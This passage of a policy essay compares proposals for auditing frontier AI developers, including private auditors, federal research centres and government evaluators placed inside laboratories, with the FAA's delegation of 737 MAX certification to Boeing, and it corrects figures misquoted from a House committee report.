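Brundage and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the FAA. They argue that letting a company certify itself creates dangerous conflicts of interest, and they want independent auditors with access to a developer's models, training records, board minutes and staff. As evidence, they write that Boeing "self-certified 96%" of the MAX's parts, citing the House committee's report.

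The committee's figures for delegation are different:

- FAA designees performed more than 90 percent of certification activities "in many instances".
- The figure of about 94 percent for 2018 covers four manufacturers together, a year after the FAA certified the MAX.
- On the MAX itself, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013, or 32 percent, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, or 87 percent.

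None of these figures is 96 percent, and they count activities or tasks, not parts. The claim needs a better source before anyone repeats it. Brundage and colleagues also write that 29 percent of Boeing's representatives feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. The committee wrote more narrowly that 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported undue pressure.

The FAA rejected the word "self-certified" after the crashes, as it had in 2005. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told a House panel in May 2019 that delegation "is not self-certification", because the agency kept strict oversight authority, according to Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing’s Max Jet review to company*. But the FAA used little of that authority on MCAS.

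The correct figures still support the argument for outside auditors. The FAA delegated 87 percent of the work, and the increase during the project is more worrying than the total, because the FAA gave up many tasks it had first chosen to keep. But independence did not help EASA notice MCAS, so the auditors' access to internal records would probably matter more than their independence.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to trust the company. They recommend the lowest level, which they consider the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI, and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models or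 other products, and would benefit if audits became common.

### Who selects, pays and dismisses the assessor

The proposals can be compared by asking who controls the assessor's job. Where a proposal leaves this open, the table gives the likeliest arrangement.

| Assessor | Selected by | Paid by | Dismissed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing ODA unit member | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing | Boeing or the FAA |
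| Federally funded research centre | Defense Department | Federal government | Federal government |
| Private auditor | Developer, under rules against shopping around | Usually the developer | Developer; an accrediting body could also bar it |
| Competing private regulator | Developer | Developer | Developer; the government could also bar it |
| Government evaluator inside a laboratory | Government | Government | Government |

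The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October 2026 that the Defense Department appoint existing research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess advanced models under the June executive order. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

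Adding an assessor costs time and money. The federation replies that the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That reduces the cost, though their experts presumably have other work. The greater weakness is political. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 and could reasonably doubt an assessor that the Pentagon had chosen and could dismiss. The centres would also have to wait for developers to volunteer their models, as the government does now.

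Private auditors are less exposed to political pressure than a government agency, but they depend more on the companies they audit, which pay them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing the disastrous failures of financial auditors at Enron and Wirecard. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before taking a job with a developer or after leaving one, and work under standard terms that stop companies from choosing the most lenient firm. A non-profit body with government backing would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer.

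Those safeguards would all help, and the last is the most important. An auditor that gets half its income from one developer has a reason to be lenient, whatever it discloses. If developers paid into a common fund and a public body assigned the auditors, an auditor would not lose a client by writing a harsh report. The public body would still need to tell good audits from bad ones, which it could do by giving auditors models with planted faults.

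Brundage and colleagues also argue that governments cannot pay enough to keep experts, and that private auditing would stop any one institution from having too much power over AI oversight. What happened to the American centre strengthens the second argument. The first is less certain, because auditing firms would compete with developers for the same people.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that included placing evaluators inside AI laboratories. They could learn of an abandoned test or a worrying result that the company would never send to an outsider. Someone in a similar position at Boeing might have heard about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS on the MAX.

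But some members of Boeing's ODA unit did know about it, and apparently kept it inside the company. So who employs the evaluator matters more than where the evaluator works. An engineer who had worked both as a DER and in Boeing's ODA unit told the Seattle Times that DERs "knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone. An evaluator inside an AI laboratory should therefore work for the government or an independent auditor, and be free to call the office at any time.

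Even a government evaluator may come to share the company's views after a year of working among its staff. Rotating evaluators between developers would reduce this risk, but they would know each company less well. Evaluators might also see a danger and be unable to stop it, though Amodei's proposal would let the government block risky training. Because Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies the rules would cover, the details of his proposal deserve scrutiny, especially who would choose the evaluators. But Anthropic would gain little control over people whom the government selected, paid and could dismiss.

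Government evaluators are better protected from pressure by developers than private auditors are, but more exposed to pressure from politicians. A country could use both, so that pressure on one would not silence the other. They would still share a weakness if both relied on the developer's description of its model, so at least one would need to be able to search the company's records and run its own tests.
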